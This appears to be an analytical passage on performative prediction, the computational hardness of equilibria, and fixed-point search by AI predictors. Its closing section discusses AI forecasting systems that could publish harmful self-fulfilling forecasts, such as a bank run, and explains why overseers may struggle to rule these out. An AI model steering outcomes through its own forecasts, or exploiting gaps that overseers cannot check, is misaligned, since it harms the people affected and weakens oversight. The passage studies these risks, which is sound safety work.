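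The forecaster also has to learn f before publishing it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study how to do this from past records in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. Their method uses the old forecast as one of the inputs for predicting the outcome, so the records have to include past forecasts, and even then there may not be enough data to learn f.

Suppose that x is a party's share of fundraising in a district, the forecast is always 0.5x, and the true chance of winning turns out to be 0.5x. The chance may be 0.5x whatever the forecast is, but it could also be 0.4x plus 0.2 times the forecast, or 0.3x plus 0.4 times the forecast. All three formulas fit the records perfectly, but they give different chances once the forecaster changes its method.

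Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records are enough to estimate a forecast's effect. In the first, the old forecasts contained some randomness, so similar districts received different forecasts. In the second, the old forecasting model was more complicated than the real relationship between inputs and outcomes, and its irregularities varied the forecasts much as randomness would. In the third, forecasts take only a few values. If a service rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, two almost identical districts may get forecasts of 0.4 and 0.5, and the difference in their outcomes shows the effect of the forecast.

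A predictor may lose little accuracy by ignoring how its forecasts affect outcomes if its forecasting method changes only slightly. If raising the forecast by one unit raises the outcome by α, the squared error of a model trained under the old forecasts rises by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts. With α = 0.2 and forecasts that change by 0.1, the increase is 0.0004.

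These results assume that each person's outcome depends only on their own forecast, so they don't cover districts that affect one another. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave such spill-overs for future work.

### If a laptop can't find it

The remark about laptops and markets that Daskalakis and colleagues quote comes from the computer scientist Kamal Jain. Economists often predict that people will reach an equilibrium without saying how. Jain argues that a market is itself a kind of computer, so it can't be relied on to solve problems that other computers can't. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* goes further and requires any equilibrium concept meant to predict behaviour to be efficiently computable. Roughgarden traces this kind of criticism back at least to Michael Rabin, decades before PPAD.

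The same argument applies to prices. *Can Markets Compute Equilibria?*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, considers an economy in which people want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The fastest known methods for finding its equilibrium prices take time that grows exponentially with the number of goods. Robert Axtell, in a 2005 abstract reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, concludes that a central auctioneer could not plausibly set equilibrium prices. He instead describes trade between small, temporary groups. Such trade always settles down, but the result depends on the order of the trades, so a forecaster would need to know the history as well as the equilibrium.

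If anything, Jain's comparison overstates the market's ability to find an equilibrium. Ehud Kalai's *Technical Perspective*, a commentary printed with the overview by Daskalakis and colleagues, points out that the hardness results apply even if someone coordinates all the players centrally. Real players are dispersed, and each may know only their own payoffs.

Kalai also gives the main reply to Jain, that a game designed to defeat an algorithm is unlikely to resemble the games people play. Researchers have found fast methods for many restricted classes of games and for games generated at random. Roughgarden is wary of the random games because, under the usual definitions, they have no chance of having the special structure that economists study. Success on them may therefore be weak evidence about the games that matter. He prefers to identify the structure of an application and prove that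 this structure makes the problem easy.

The best practical evidence against Jain's claim comes from assigning university courses. In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) study a system that gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and puts a price on each course. Each student gets the best timetable they can afford, and the system looks for prices at which demand matches the available places. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that an approximate solution exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

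Their algorithm raises the prices of oversubscribed courses and lowers those of undersubscribed ones. At each step, it also looks for tiny changes to the students' budgets that would remove the remaining mismatches. The previous method took about a day on many cloud servers. The new one solves the largest real cases available to them in under an hour on an ordinary laptop, with no mismatch. Two of the paper's five authors are founding directors of the company that sells the system, and the data came from only a few schools.

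These prices resemble a published forecast because students react to the whole list and their reactions have to match the places available. The algorithm's success suggests that real reactions can be far simpler than the ones in hardness proofs. However, it finds exact solutions partly by adjusting students' budgets, which changes how they react to a given set of prices, and a forecaster usually can't change its readers' reactions in this way.

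Budish and colleagues also found that students at one of three schools could have gained by misreporting their preferences in a simple way, until an extra rule made this much harder. A forecaster who asks campaigns how they would respond to each forecast should likewise expect some of them to lie.

Another reply to Jain is that people may settle for an approximate equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* mentions anonymous games, in which players care how many others choose each action but not who they are. For any fixed tolerance, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium of these games. A commuter choosing between two roads usually cares only about the number of cars on each, so a traffic forecaster needs to publish just one number.

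Allowing a tolerance doesn't help in every game. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* describes a proof by Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein that no method of adapting to past play quickly reaches even an approximate Nash equilibrium in every game, because the players may need to communicate too much information. If 100 people each choose between two restaurants and care about who goes where, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, far more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang (about 2⁵⁹). Each person may have a different preference for every arrangement, but in each round they learn how much they like only one.

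Correlated equilibria are easier to learn than Nash equilibria. Quanta Magazine suggests that 100 rounds might be enough for the record of play to look as if a mediator had been advising the players. A forecaster can use this to predict how often each outcome will occur over many rounds, but it is little help in predicting the next round.

Jain's argument is strongest when nobody publishes a forecast, because players who are told the equilibrium don't have to search for it or communicate to reach it. A forecaster with the outcome map f doesn't need to assume that people reach an equilibrium, because f already describes what they do. But if the forecaster has searched for a self-consistent forecast and failed, it can't assume that events will move towards one anyway.

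### AI predictors that look for fixed points

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The reasoner treats these probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs trade, and each program's trades depend continuously on the current prices. Every day, the reasoner must find prices at which the traders' combined orders can't make more than a tiny profit, whichever statements turn out to be true.

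The existence proof applies Brouwer's theorem to a map that raises the price of a statement when traders want to buy and lowers it when they want to sell, keeping prices between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the orders for each statement cancel out unless its price is 0 or 1, and in those cases the traders can't profit from the orders that remain.

The reasoner finds such prices by brute force, trying one list of rational numbers after another. On day n it accepts prices that allow a profit of up to 2⁻ⁿ. If the search on day 20 covered 20 statements with a grid spacing of 2⁻²⁰, there would be about 2⁴⁰⁰ lists to try. Brute force is enough to show that such a reasoner is possible in principle, but a practical system would need another method.

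Ordinary training can move a predictor towards a fixed point without an explicit search. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) considers training that adjusts a forecast to reduce its error while treating the outcome as fixed. A "stop-gradient" is an instruction that makes the training calculation ignore the forecast's effect on the outcome. Training on recorded outcomes ignores this effect automatically, because changing the model can't change the records.

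With squared error, the slope of the loss is then 2(p - f(p)), so each training step moves the forecast partway towards its outcome. The slope is zero only at a self-consistent forecast.

Training of this kind may never settle. Consider two districts with

- f₁ = 0.75 + 1.5p₁ - 2p₂
- f₂ = -1.25 + 2p₁ + 1.5p₂

and outcomes limited to values between 0 and 1. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5 for both. From 0.6 and 0.5, the outcomes are 0.65 and 0.70, and a step a tenth of the way there gives 0.605 and 0.52. The straight-line distance from the solution has grown from 0.1 to 0.107. Smaller steps also lead away from the solution, and the forecasts end up circling it.

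This example takes a minute to solve with algebra, but no training method is fast on every map. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that their query bound applies to repeated retraining and to any more sophisticated method that learns only from the data each model produces.

### Does hardness limit self-fulfilling forecasts?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses using AI systems to predict the future. It warns that if a prediction affects what it predicts, several predictions may be self-consistent, some of them harmful, and users may have no control over which one the system gives. Computational hardness might seem to reduce this danger, because a system can't publish a harmful self-consistent forecast that it can't find.

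This argument has some merit for large forecasts. A system searching for the most damaging self-consistent forecast for 435 interacting districts might face an NP-hard problem, and it might not find any self-consistent forecast at all. Its forecasts would then miss, and its overseers could measure by how much, at least if they had a simulator or enough repeated outcomes.

The protection doesn't extend to forecasts of a single number, and one number is enough to start a bank run. A system also doesn't need to search for a harmful forecast to reach one. If it announces a 0.65 chance of a run in the bank example, then keeps publishing the resulting probability as its next forecast, the figure rises to 0.66, then 0.67, and reaches 0.86 after twelve rounds. No forecast along the way differs from the resulting probability by more than about 0.022. If the first forecast had been 0.55, the figure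 would have fallen towards 0.1. The depositors' reactions move the forecast towards a fixed point, and the starting forecast determines which one.

A forecast can also do harm without being self-consistent, as when the announcement of a certain run makes one very likely.

Hardness can even make oversight more difficult. A regulator who wants to confirm that a forecasting system has no harmful self-consistent forecast available must generally rule out every candidate. The game of claims and challenges shows that this can be as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. The system, however, only has to come across one harmful forecast, perhaps by luck or through ordinary training.

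In the design by Bengio and colleagues, software outside the predictor chooses between self-consistent forecasts by published criteria. This moves the search to that software but doesn't make it easier. For a single yes-or-no question, the software can test a fine grid of forecasts and, if the map isn't too steep, find all the approximately self-consistent ones before choosing. For a long list of interacting forecasts, it may have to accept the first self-consistent set it finds, so the starting point could matter more than the published criteria. Asking the predictor for fewer numbers at a time would make the search and oversight easier.
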